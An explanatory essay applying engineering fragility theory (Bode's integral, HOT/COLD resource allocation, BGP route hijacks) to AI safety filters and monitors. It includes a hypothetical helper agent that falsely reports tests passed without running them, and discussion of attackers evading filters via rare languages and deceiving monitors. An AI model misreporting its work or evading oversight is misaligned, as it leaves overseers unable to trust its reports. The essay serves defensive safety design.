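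Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, defines fragility by how a system responds to variation. Let $V(x)$ be how well a system does under a load $x$. The system is fragile to swings of size $d$ if

$$\frac{V(x+d)+V(x-d)}{2} < V(x),$$

which means that variation does harm even when the average load stays the same. If the left side is larger, the system benefits from variation, and Taleb calls it *antifragile*. If the two sides are equal, the system is robust to such swings.

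For example, suppose a company's reviewers can check 100 alerts a day. If 100 alerts arrive every day, they check them all. If quiet days alternate with days of 200 alerts, they leave an average of 50 a day unchecked, even though nothing has broken and even if they know the pattern in advance. The filter that raises those alerts would be antifragile if its developers learned enough from irregular bursts of attacks to make it safer than it would have been under steady traffic. *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) adapts the terms "fragile" and "antifragile" to AI by tracking how far a system falls short of the best feasible one as conditions change.

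### Bode's integral

None of these definitions implies that gaining robustness in one place must increase fragility elsewhere. Csete and Doyle make that stronger claim for feedback systems and call it a "conservation of fragility" law. It rests on a theorem by Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs.

In a feedback loop, a device measures its own output and corrects it. Consider a motor that holds a camera level on a boat. Waves tilt the camera, a sensor measures the tilt, and the motor turns the camera back. Engineers describe the waves as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. For an oscillation of frequency $\omega$, the sensitivity $|S(j\omega)|$ is the size of the tilt with feedback divided by its size without feedback. A value below 1 means that feedback reduces the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it amplifies it. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity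 Integral Constraints*, state the theorem as

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

It holds under four conditions:

- The loop is linear, so doubling the disturbance doubles the response, and its properties do not change over time.
- The system is stable with feedback.
- The system has no unstable part that feedback has to hold in check.
- The loop responds weakly enough to fast oscillations. Formally, its transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials that describes the response at each frequency, has at least two more poles (roots of the denominator) than zeros (roots of the numerator).

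If feedback halves the disturbance over one band of frequencies, it must double the disturbance over an equally wide band, or raise it slightly over a much wider one. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. In the camera example, the effect comes from delay. The motor's correction arrives in time to cancel most of the tilt during a slow roll, but during a faster one the boat may already be tilting the other way when the correction arrives, so the correction adds to the tilt.

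A simple model of the camera motor has the transfer function $K/(s(s+1))$, where $K$ is the strength of the feedback. It meets all four conditions, and its sensitivity is

$$|S(j\omega)| = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2(\omega^2+1)}{(K-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2}}.$$

The table gives the tilt that remains with feedback, as a multiple of the tilt without it.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Weak feedback ($K=1$) | Strong feedback ($K=4$) |
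|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

Stronger feedback suppresses the slow roll four times as well, but it raises the worst amplification at any frequency from 1.47 to 2.28.

The theorem does not imply that harm is conserved, however, because it weights every frequency equally, while real disturbances are stronger at some frequencies than at others. If 99% of the waves' power is at frequency 0.1 and 1% is at frequency 2, the strong feedback removes about 95% of the mean squared tilt. If all the power moves to frequency 2, the same feedback makes the mean squared tilt five times as large as it would be without feedback. Csete and Doyle therefore advise engineers to place the amplification where uncertainties are relatively small. Designs that follow this advice handle the expected hazards well but perform badly when the hazards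 change.

Reduction and amplification balance only under certain conditions, one of which is that the loop has at least two more poles than zeros. Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through a loop with the transfer function $(s+1)/s^2$, which has only one more. Its integral is $-\pi/2$, so reduction outweighs amplification. This loop cuts the roll at frequency 0.1 to a hundredth and never amplifies any frequency by more than about 15%. Real motors and sensors usually add delays that restore the condition at high frequencies. When the system has an unstable part that feedback must stabilize, the integral is positive and amplification outweighs reduction.

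### Extending the law to safety layers

A similar law for AI safety layers would mean that every gain against one kind of attack creates a matching loss against another. The argument for it needs three premises:

1. Hazards lie on a common scale, as frequencies do, so that a stack's sensitivity to all of them has a meaningful total.
2. Some constraint prevents developers from reducing this total below a fixed limit.
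3. Existing stacks have already reached the limit.

The first premise is doubtful. Frequencies have a natural scale, and a linear system responds to each one separately, but categories of attack depend on who draws them up. If a developer splits one category of cyberattack into ten, any sum over categories changes while the stack stays the same. Weighting the categories by probability would avoid this, but then the total would change whenever attackers changed their habits.

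The second premise fails for simple filters, at least in the form that Bode's theorem suggests. His limit exists because the feedback loop is linear and cannot react to a disturbance before it happens. A filter that judges a single request has no feedback loop, so it makes no late corrections that could amplify a disturbance. If the rest of the system stays the same, a layer that only blocks text cannot make the model's answers more harmful. Its drawbacks are mostly false refusals, and the harm from these need not equal the layer's benefit.

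Some parts of AI safety do resemble feedback loops. Developers patch filters after reports of bypasses, and agents try again after a gate has blocked them. These loops have delays, so they could overshoot. Software runs in discrete steps, but this is not an obstacle, since Emami-Naeini and de Roover's companion paper also derives the integral for discrete time. The harder problem is that these loops are far from linear. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) write that such limits can be generalized to nonlinear systems but that many questions remain open. No such theorem is known for filters or safety training.

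The third premise conflicts with what developers have achieved. Anthropic both widened the safety margin and reduced false positives between Fable 5's launch and Fable 5.1. The earlier safeguards must therefore have been short of the limit, if there is one, and a system short of its limit can improve in several ways at once.

*Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) describes how a fast, inaccurate layer and a slow, accurate one can together form a system that is both fast and accurate. Safety filters can be combined in the same way. Suppose a quick filter misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. The developer lowers its threshold until it misses only 1% but flags 20% of harmless requests, then sends everything it flags to a slower filter that misses 2% and blocks 1%. If the two filters' errors are independent, the pair misses about 3% of harmful requests and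 blocks 0.2% of harmless ones. Both rates are lower than the quick filter's original rates, and 80% of harmless requests skip the slower filter, but the pair uses more computing.

Fixed budgets still force choices. If a developer cannot improve a filter and will not tolerate more false refusals, making it stricter on biology means making it laxer on something else. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) similarly argues that when layered control systems evolve with a fixed resource budget, getting better at one task may make them fragile at others. But this tradeoff applies within a given budget, and a better classifier or more computing power can relax it.

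### Doyle's case for a general tradeoff

Doyle has argued for decades that the tradeoff extends well beyond feedback circuits. Alderson and Doyle point out that theorists in separate fields found hard limits: Carnot for engines, Shannon for communication channels, Turing for computation and Bode for feedback. In *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, Doyle and Csete (2011) describe tradeoffs between efficiency and robustness, and between robustness to different disturbances, as "necessities and not accidents", though they add that designers still have many choices within the limits. Doyle again describes layered architectures, from bacteria to AI, as responses to unavoidable constraints in a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026).

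The best worked example comes from Chandra and colleagues, who studied how cells turn sugar into ATP, the molecule that carries their energy. Feedback on one enzyme keeps the ATP level steady when demand changes. In their model, stronger feedback reduced the lasting error but made the level swing, and beyond a certain strength the swings never died out. They proved limits that no linear controller acting on that enzyme can avoid, however complex it is. Adding feedback on a second enzyme stopped the endless swings at a strength that had caused them, without increasing the lasting error, but this requires more complex enzymes. They add that organisms that can anticipate disturbances, for instance by sight or through a daily rhythm, can greatly relax such limits.

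This example supports Doyle's view that limits are common, but it also shows that a limit on one design may not hold after a redesign. Cells have had billions of years to use up the improvements that make nothing else worse, while AI safety stacks are a few years old and still change every few months. Alderson and Doyle concede that the known limits are "a poor foundation for an integrated theory of robustness", because each depends on its own assumptions. Turing's result, for example, rules out a perfect gate for inspecting programs before they run, since no checker can correctly predict the behavior of every possible program. But it does not imply that catching more harmful programs of one type means missing more of another.

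Because such limits have turned up in so many fields, a developer who improves one layer has good reason to check whether something else got worse. Another layer can get worse even where no such limit applies. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, describes how an organism that corrects the errors of its parts reduces the evolutionary pressure on those parts, which may then become less reliable. Similarly, a company with a strong output filter might put less work into training its model to refuse, because fewer of the model's mistakes would reach users. The stack could look as safe as before while depending more and more on the filter. Regularly testing the model with the filter switched off would reveal any decline in the model's own refusals.

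## Dividing a safety budget: average loss against worst loss

Resources a developer uses to prevent one kind of failure can't be used to prevent another. Doyle and Carlson (2000) study this tradeoff in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, using the probability-loss-resource (PLR) model, the version of HOT that fits wildfire records best. Because the model doesn't represent physical space, it can also describe a developer dividing a budget among safety measures.

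### The square-root rule

As in the wildfire version, failures of kind $i$ have the probability $p_i$, receive resources $r_i$ from a total budget $R$, and cause a loss $l_i$ that shrinks as $r_i$ grows. The designer minimizes the average loss:

$$J = \sum_i p_i\,l_i, \qquad \sum_i r_i \le R.$$

Suppose that $l_i = 1/r_i$, so that doubling the resources halves the loss. Giving kind $i$ slightly more then reduces the average loss at a rate of $p_i/r_i^2$. If this rate were higher for one kind than for another, the designer could lower the average by moving resources to the kind with the higher rate. At the best split all the rates are therefore equal, which makes $r_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. Since the resources add up to $R$,

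$$r_i = R\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J = \frac{1}{R}\Big(\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}\Big)^2.$$

A failure that is 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the resources and does ten times the damage when it occurs.

This is the wildfire rule, $r_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+d)}$, with $d = 1$. Doyle and Carlson write $\beta$ instead of $d$ because the exponent need not involve a number of dimensions. A larger $\beta$ means a more even split. When $\beta = 0$, the loss falls only with the logarithm of the resources, and the best split is proportional to the probabilities. This case is Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, in which common symbols get short codes. No geometry determines $\beta$ for a filter, so the square root ($\beta = 1$) is only a convenient assumption.

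### An example with four languages

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer pays people to label training examples for an input filter, and the next harmful request will be in English with probability 0.9, Spanish with probability 0.09, Swahili with probability 0.009 and Icelandic with probability 0.001. If the developer spends $r_i$ of a total budget of 1 on language $i$, the average harm from a harmful request in that language is $l_i = 1/r_i$. One unit of loss is the harm that would remain in a language if the developer spent the whole budget on it.

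The square roots of the four probabilities add up to about 1.375. English therefore gets 0.949/1.375, or 69% of the budget, while Icelandic gets 2.3%. The losses are about 1.45 for English, 4.58 for Spanish, 14.5 for Swahili and 43.5 for Icelandic, and they average 1.89. An equal split would give a loss of 4 in every language, so optimization cuts the average loss by more than half.

If harmful requests later become equally likely in all four languages, the optimized filter's average loss is 16.0, while the equal split's is still 4. But the optimized filter keeps its advantage until the change is fairly large, with about 15% of harmful requests spread evenly over the languages and the rest following the old pattern.

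In this example, optimization makes the filter worse at handling the unexpected, because every English example labelled uses money that could have paid for an Icelandic one. Adding money to the budget and spending it on English would not have this effect.

### COLD design

Under the optimized split, one loss of 43.5 counts as no worse than 30 losses of 1.45. Economists call this risk neutrality. Newman and colleagues propose an alternative called COLD design, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations", which leads to fewer very large losses but a slightly worse average.

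In their forest model, a COLD designer maximizes the average of a utility function,

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the share of the forest that burns and $\alpha$ describes the designer's attitude to risk. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives HOT. Below 1, each additional loss counts for more than the one before. Below 0, the utility falls without limit as $s$ approaches 1, so the designer will do anything to avoid losing the whole forest. With $\alpha = -3$, a fire that burns 90% of the forest counts as about 140 times as bad as one that burns half of it, compared with 1.8 times under HOT.

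The best patch sizes then satisfy

$$p\,s^{(d+1)/d}\,(1-s)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on the total amount of firebreak. For small patches the factor $(1-s)^{\alpha-1}$ is close to 1, which leaves the HOT rule. For large patches the factor grows quickly, so the designer has to make them smaller than HOT would. With $\alpha = -5$, fire sizes follow the HOT power law over only about 20% of their range.

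This utility function only works for losses between 0 and 1, so the language example needs a different one. A simple choice is to minimize the expected square of the loss, $\sum_i p_i/r_i^2$. By the same reasoning as before, $r_i$ is then proportional to the cube root of $p_i$.

| | Square-root split (HOT) | Cube-root split (COLD) | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in English | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4 |
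| Loss in Spanish | 4.58 | 3.84 | 4 |
| Loss in Swahili | 14.5 | 8.28 | 4 |
| Loss in Icelandic | 43.5 | 17.2 | 4 |
| Average, as planned | 1.89 | 2.04 | 4 |
| Average, all languages equally likely | 16.0 | 7.8 | 4 |

The cube-root split raises the average loss by 8% and cuts the loss in Icelandic by 60%. Penalizing even higher powers of the loss would bring the split closer to an equal split, which minimizes the worst loss.

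Newman and colleagues also measured how much risk aversion reduced the yield of their simulated forest. The mean yield was 0.904 for HOT, 0.900 for $\alpha = -3$ and 0.888 for $\alpha = -5$. Going from HOT to $\alpha = -5$ lowers the yield by less than 2%, but it raises the combined loss from fires and firebreaks by about 17%, from 9.6% of the forest to 11.2%. They caution that the reduction in yield could be larger in other models, including PLR models and forests where each firebreak takes away more yield.

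They also conjecture that COLD designs cope better with changed hazards and flawed barriers, since their largest patches are smaller. The language example supports this for changed hazards, but only partly for flawed barriers. If a bug wastes half the resources spent on English, the average loss rises by 1.30 under the square-root split and by 1.60 under the cube-root split, which already protected English less.

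### Estimating the probabilities

Both the square-root and the cube-root split require the probability of each kind of failure. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that developers of systems built on language models can supply these probabilities. Conventional risk analysis multiplies the frequency of each possible event by its consequences and adds up the results, much like the sum in the PLR model. They argue that language-model systems are too new and complex for this, particularly when attackers adapt. Until better data exist, they recommend measures that work without probabilities, such as fail-safe designs and combinations of different filters.

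Developers can estimate the frequency of common failures from their logs but have little data on rare ones. Doyle and Carlson warn that errors in estimating small probabilities are especially dangerous, because few resources protect against rare failures. Suppose harmful requests in Icelandic make up 1% of the total, ten times the developer's estimate, and those in English make up 89.1%. The average loss is then 2.27 for the square-root split and 2.18 for the more risk-averse cube-root split, so the cube-root split is better even on average. The best split for the true probabilities would average 2.07.

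Machine-learning researchers sometimes deal with an unknown mix of cases by training for the worst possible mix. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) does this for medical data, where the combinations of tests that doctors order may change over time. A mix's average loss can't exceed the loss of its worst group, so training for the worst mix means minimizing the worst group's loss. In the language example, that leads to the equal split.

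An equal split still depends on the developer's list of failures. If the developer listed ten dialects of English separately, English would receive 10/13 of the budget. If Finnish were missing from the list, none of the three splits would pay for any Finnish examples.

### Protection that carries over

Manning and colleagues note that in the PLR model, the kinds of failure affect one another only through the shared budget. Real safety measures, however, often overlap. For instance, a filter trained on English examples of a request might also recognize that request in Icelandic.

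Suppose a tenth of the resources spent on each language also count towards every other language. The loss in Icelandic under the square-root split then drops from 43.5 to 8.3. If all four languages become equally likely, the optimized filter's average loss is 4.8 instead of 16.0, compared with 3.1 for the equal split. The optimized filter is still more fragile, but by a much smaller margin.

Some measures protect against every kind of failure. In disaster planning, Zhuang and Bier (2007) describe an "all-hazards approach", which favors protections that work in any type of emergency. A sandbox similarly works whatever language the request was in.

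Carry-over can also speed up repairs. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a developer who keeps testing a system and repairs each weakness found. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, in 10 families of 100, and each round of testing tries one attack at random. If each repair blocks only the attack it was made for, their formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds until the system blocks all 1,000. If each repair blocks a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds.

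These results assume that later updates preserve earlier repairs. Majumdar and Chavan warn that this assumption can fail because further training can disrupt what a model learned in safety training. How much protection carries over probably differs between layers, and only experiments can measure it.

### Whether developers minimize the average

Anthropic's broad block on biology queries at Fable 5's launch was closer to COLD than to HOT, because the company accepted many false refusals to reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe. Standard training methods are closer to risk neutral. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a model to give answers that score high on average according to human preferences. A variant, Safe RLHF, also limits harm, but *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) objects that it typically limits only the expected harm and guarantees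 nothing about the worst answers.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one risk-averse version of this training, which maximizes the average score of the worst answers, for example the worst 1%, instead of the average over all answers. By the same measure, the worst 1% of cases in the language example have an average loss of 17.4 under the square-root split, 9.2 under the cube-root split and 4 under the equal split.

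*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* requires that, for any level of harm, the new model exceeds that level no more often than a reference model does. In experiments, this made models more robust to safety violations, and risk aversion again had little effect on helpfulness, which remained about the same as with ordinary Safe RLHF. However, the worst answers during training may be milder than the worst ones after release.

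In tests, existing filters protect against some harms better than others, but they don't simply favor common harms. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured how well filters enforce various platforms' safety policies using F1, a score that equals 1 when a filter finds every harmful case and raises no false alarms. On cases based on Instagram's policies, the filters averaged 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *Poly-Guard* suggests that developers paid too little attention to some risks. It also found that attempts to evade the filters succeeded less often in high-severity categories, so developers may be giving severe harms extra weight.

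Weighting harms by severity does not by itself make a design risk-averse. Manning and colleagues point out that the $p_i$ in the PLR model can be any weights, so a designer can multiply each probability by the severity of the harm and still minimize an average. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, contrast coding tasks, where errors may be frequent but mild, with medical tasks, where they may be rarer but more harmful. If medical failures were 100 times rarer and 100 times as severe, a designer minimizing the average loss would give both fields the same resources. Kim and colleagues consider basing such decisions on the risk of extreme losses, instead of the average error, an unsolved problem.

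### When an attacker chooses the failure

Doyle and Carlson's basic model assumes that spending on protection does not change how likely each failure is. This is reasonable when sparks cause the failures, but not when attackers do.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how this can mislead a defender. In their example, a terrorist can carry out attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Without a defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000 or from both to 200,000.

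A conventional analysis predicts attack B and recommends defending only against it. But if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000. If the terrorist could find out little beforehand, defending only against B would be right. Since defenders rarely know what attackers can find out, Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of possible probabilities and minimizing the largest expected loss within it.

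The best split also depends on how much each extra unit of protection achieves. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) assumes that each unit has the same effect at a given site, however much protection the site already has. Under that assumption, the defender should concentrate resources where they have the most effect if the hazards are chance events, but spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if there is an attacker. The PLR model keeps some protection for rare failures even when hazards occur by chance, because $1/r_i$ grows without bound as $r_i$ approaches zero.

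In the language example, an attacker who can translate requests would always choose Icelandic. The loss would then be 43.5 under the square-root split, 17.2 under the cube-root split and 4 under the equal split. Once such attackers send more than about 0.6% of all harmful requests, the cube-root split has a lower average loss than the square-root split. Above about 5%, the equal split does too.

Kim and colleagues propose treating AI oversight as a security game, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it before attacking. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan partly random patrols. Kim and colleagues recommend adding similar randomness to checks on AI training data, so that attackers cannot predict which items will escape inspection. They acknowledge that attackers seldom see the whole plan, but consider it cautious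 to assume that they do.

Attackers also choose how hard to try, which Majumdar and Chavan include in a second model. Let $m$ be the rate at which the defender finds and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it, and $\mu$ the rate at which the defender repairs the system after a break-in. The probability of a break-in is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{\theta}},$$

where the threshold $\theta$ is higher if a break-in is worth more to the attacker or if searching is easier or cheaper. When $m\mu$ is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker gets in half the time. At the threshold, searching no longer pays and the attacker gives up.

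Spending on safety can therefore make failures less likely as well as smaller, but the basic PLR model leaves out the effect on likelihood. Deterring every attack may still cost more than the damage it prevents, in which case the defender in Majumdar and Chavan's model is better off tolerating some break-ins. Their model includes only one weakness, so it does not cover an attacker who switches to another, such as by trying Icelandic after failing in English.

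## What the Internet shows about lost parts and misbehaving parts

The Internet is a popular test case for claims about robust-yet-fragile systems because engineers know how its parts work and can check the claims. Its routers, the machines that pass data from one link to the next, often fail without users noticing, yet a single false message has made a major website unreachable in much of the world. In the 2000s, researchers disagreed about what the Internet's weak point was.

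### The argument about hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási looked for the weak point in the pattern of connections of scale-free networks. In these networks the number of links per node follows a power law, so most nodes have only a few links and a few hubs have many. When they removed a random 5% of the nodes from a simulated scale-free network of 10,000, the average shortest path between the remaining nodes stayed the same. When they instead removed the 5% with the most links, that average doubled. The network broke into small fragments once they had removed about 18% of the nodes, starting with the most linked.

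They then repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Losing a random 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on path lengths, but losing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them. They concluded that scale-free networks trade the ability to survive attacks for tolerance of random errors.

Each node on this map, however, stood for a whole network run by one organization, such as a phone company or a university, rather than a single router. The links stood for business relationships. Removing a node therefore means switching off all of an organization's routers at once. The increase in path length also does not measure how much traffic the remaining network could carry.

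Other researchers had reported hubs among the routers themselves. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle, in *Mathematics and the Internet* (2009), call the scale-free Internet a "myth" and attribute these hubs to traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses a message passes. A router has a separate address for each of its connections, so traceroute can make one machine look like several. Some networks also hide their internal routers from the tool, which can make a continent-wide network look like a single machine with a huge number of links. Willinger and colleagues also consider the data behind the map of organizations too poor to establish a power law. Their criticism weakens the argument from hubs, but it does not prove that the Internet would survive losing its largest organizations.

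### Two networks with the same link counts

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, showed that a power law does not by itself create a weak point. They compared small model networks with the same degree sequence (the list of how many links each node has). In one, the hub network, the nodes with the most links sit in the center and connect to one another. Another, the designed network, is a simplified version of Abilene, an academic network whose core linked routers in 11 US cities. Its best-connected nodes sit at the edge, where they collect traffic from users.

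A simple sum tells the two arrangements apart. If $d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$, then

$$s = \sum_{(i,j)} d_i\,d_j,$$

where the sum runs over all links. It is large when well-connected nodes link to one another. As a share of the largest value possible with these link counts, $s$ is 1.0 for the hub network and 0.34 for the designed one. A typical network grown at random scored 0.61, and a random process would almost never produce a value as low as 0.34. Researchers who study only randomly grown networks are therefore very unlikely to come across one that resembles the real Internet.

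To compare performance, Doyle and colleagues gave each user $i$ a demand $x_i$, set the traffic between users $i$ and $j$ to $\alpha x_i x_j$, and raised $\alpha$ as far as the routers' capacities allowed. The designed network carried about $5.76 \times 10^{11}$ bits per second, about 118 times the hub network's $4.89 \times 10^9$. In the hub network, the central routers filled up while the others were nearly idle. This measure penalizes bottlenecks heavily because all traffic grows in proportion and must stop growing when any one router is full, but overloaded hubs would be a problem under any reasonable measure.

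Real engineers avoid central hubs for the same reason. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve either a few fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators tend to merge traffic from many users before sending it across the country. The core therefore consists of routers with a few very fast links, and a router with hundreds of links is probably at the edge, connecting homes or offices.

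Doyle and colleagues also removed routers one at a time until about 20% were gone, always taking the one whose loss would do the most damage. After each removal they rerouted the traffic, kept the other routers at their original capacities, and measured how much of the original traffic could still get through. The hub network failed quickly once it lost its hubs. The designed network withstood the removals well, and the most damaging ones were of core routers with few links. Even after substantial damage, it carried more traffic than the intact hub network. Losing one of the designed network's best-connected routers cut off only the low-bandwidth users attached to that router.

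These are toy models, and the hub network is the most extreme arrangement possible. Still, they refute the claim that a power law in link counts is enough to make a network vulnerable to attack. They also count against a simple reading of HOT, because the design that carried more traffic also survived attacks better. That design proved fragile when Doyle and colleagues swapped randomly chosen links. A few swaps ruined its performance but made little difference to the hub network, whose performance was already low. Carlson and Doyle had proposed this kind of rearrangement as a test for HOT systems.

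### Failing off and failing on

According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet's real weakness is in its protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. Lower layers of protocols move data over cables and between routers, and higher layers use that service to deliver web pages or email. Feedback connects the parts, so when a router stops responding, its neighbors find another path, and computers resend lost data.

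Because the rules allow any part to be missing, the Internet tolerates parts that "fail off", whether through a fault or an attack. It is much more vulnerable to parts "failing on", meaning they keep running and send harmful messages. Doyle and colleagues give worms, viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks as examples. *Design guidelines for robust Internet protocols* describes a closely related weakness, "syntactically correct responses that are not semantically correct". These responses follow the required format but have the wrong content, so a machine that checks only the format will accept them.

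Doyle and colleagues only sketch this part of their argument. They use traffic figures to show that the designed network copes with missing routers, but they do not simulate routers that send false messages. The best evidence about those routers comes from real incidents.

### How a local block took YouTube offline

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, and no central body decides how traffic travels between them. As APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) points out, anyone can join without permission or proof of competence. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbors pass the announcement on. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block.

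On February 24, 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to carry out a government order to block YouTube within the country. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what happened from recorded announcements (all times are UTC):

- Before the incident, YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses that included its website.
- At 18:47, Pakistan Telecom announced a block of 256 of these addresses. Its carrier, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. Within about two minutes the false route had spread as far as it would go, and traffic for YouTube was heading to Pakistan.
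- At 20:07, YouTube announced the same 256 addresses. Routers now had to choose by other rules, such as the shortest path, and some still chose Pakistan.
- At 20:18, YouTube announced two blocks of 128 addresses each. Every router that received these more specific routes sent its traffic back to YouTube.
- At 21:01, PCCW Global withdrew the false route.

By 18:49:30, 97 networks were carrying the false route, according to NANOG's *YouTube Hijacked* (2008). CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* notes that PCCW Global had not checked whether its customer was entitled to announce those addresses, and that BGP relies on each network passing such trust on to the next.

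The routing system spread a false route worldwide within minutes, as it normally does with any new route, and no equipment had broken down. If Pakistan Telecom's routers had lost power instead, its own customers would have lost their connection, but YouTube would have stayed up elsewhere. YouTube also relied on the routing system to recover, by announcing ever smaller blocks of addresses. Routers treat a false announcement the same way whether it comes from a careless engineer or an attacker, so both accidents and adversarial search can expose this weakness.

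### What route validation had achieved by 2026

The main defense is route origin validation. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest block that network may announce. Other networks can drop any announcement that conflicts with the record.

By early 2026, 60.3% of routes worldwide had a matching record, about six percentage points more than a year before, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Enforcement lags behind. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did not check routes at all and only 12.3% had full protection. But a few large carriers can protect many other networks. LACNIC's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* attributes the sharp drop in the spread of invalid routes mainly to the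 biggest backbone providers rejecting them.

An incident in June 2026 was very similar to the one in 2008. India ordered a ban on the messaging app Telegram, and the carrier Rcom announced Telegram's addresses to attract and discard the traffic. The false routes leaked abroad, but Madory (2026), in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, found that the one he tracked reached only 1.6% of the monitoring company Kentik's sources. He thinks this is probably because Telegram had signed records for all its routes. Part of the difference from 2008 may also be because Rcom at first announced the same address block that Telegram did, so the false route had to compete with the real one. Pakistan Telecom announced a smaller address block in 2008, and its false route had no competitor for 80 minutes.

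Two months later, an attacker got past validation altogether. The target was a block of 256 addresses that the software company Softaculous used at its hosting provider, Hetzner. Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026) explains that the attacker's announcement falsely listed Hetzner as the source of the route. Hetzner's signed record also allowed blocks as small as 256 addresses, although Hetzner normally announced a single block of 65,536. The false route therefore counted as valid. At its peak it diverted about 72% of the 368 public vantage points that Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) examined. (Virtualizor is a Softaculous product.)

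The other protections then failed one after another. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which an authority issues after checking that the applicant controls the site. In this case the authority checked from several places around the world, because a local hijack would misdirect only some of the checks. This hijack was global, so the checks reached the attacker's server and the attacker received a valid certificate. Customers' machines then connected without a warning. A signature on the software updates could still have stopped the attack, because it does not depend on where the traffic goes, but Virtualizor's update program did not check for one. A small number of customers installed a malicious update. Although the certificate checks came from different places, they were not independent, because they all relied on the same routing system.

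Validation can also block legitimate traffic, much as a filter produces false refusals. Some legitimate routes are invalid because their records are outdated, for example when a company leases out addresses and forgets to update the record. CableLabs (2026) reports that 3.1% of the address blocks with invalid routes were unreachable from at least one of the places tested. The harm from blocking legitimate traffic is small compared with the disruption that validation prevents.

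Many other harmful messages fall outside the scope of origin validation. In May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out an announcement with a corrupted field. Servillo and colleagues report that Cisco and Nokia routers discarded the field and carried on, while Juniper routers passed it along intact. Arista routers reset their connections, which interrupted service at companies including Starlink and Disney. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) discusses a long-standing rule of Internet design, which is to be "liberal in what you accept". In this case, Juniper's liberal handling spread the corrupted field, which led to an outage where Arista routers handled it strictly.

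Servillo and colleagues expect attackers to move towards such gaps as hijacking becomes less rewarding, though they admit they may be overstating the risk. If they are right, the mix of hazards will change, but validation will not have made routers any worse at handling corrupted messages. Validation has also made the Internet more resistant to false routes without taking away its ability to work around broken routers, so tolerating lost parts does not require a fixed level of vulnerability to misbehaving ones.

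### How far the comparison with AI stacks holds

Like the Internet, AI stacks rely on well-formed messages. Their components communicate in text, where a false statement can look just like a true one. Suppose a coding agent asks a helper agent to test a program. If the helper crashes, the coding agent gets no answer and can try again. But a helper that reports that every test passed, without running any, sends the same message the coding agent would get if the tests had passed.

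The Internet survives the loss of a router because other routers can do the same job. Safety layers also exchange messages, but they often do different jobs, so a stack does not always cope better with a missing layer than with one that gives wrong verdicts. If the output filter crashes, the system either fails open, letting every answer through, or fails closed, blocking every answer. If it fails open, the same harmful answers get through as with a filter that approves everything, although the developer is more likely to notice a missing filter.

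A wrong verdict is worse than none when another part of the stack acts on it. For example, if reviewers read 20% of the conversations that have no verdict from the monitor but only 1% of those it marked as safe, a harmful conversation is 20 times more likely to be reviewed when the monitor has crashed than when an attacker has deceived it. Developers could look for this problem by running the same attacks with a layer working, switched off, and set to approve everything. If more harm gets through when the layer approves everything than when it is off, other parts of the stack are relying too much on its verdicts.

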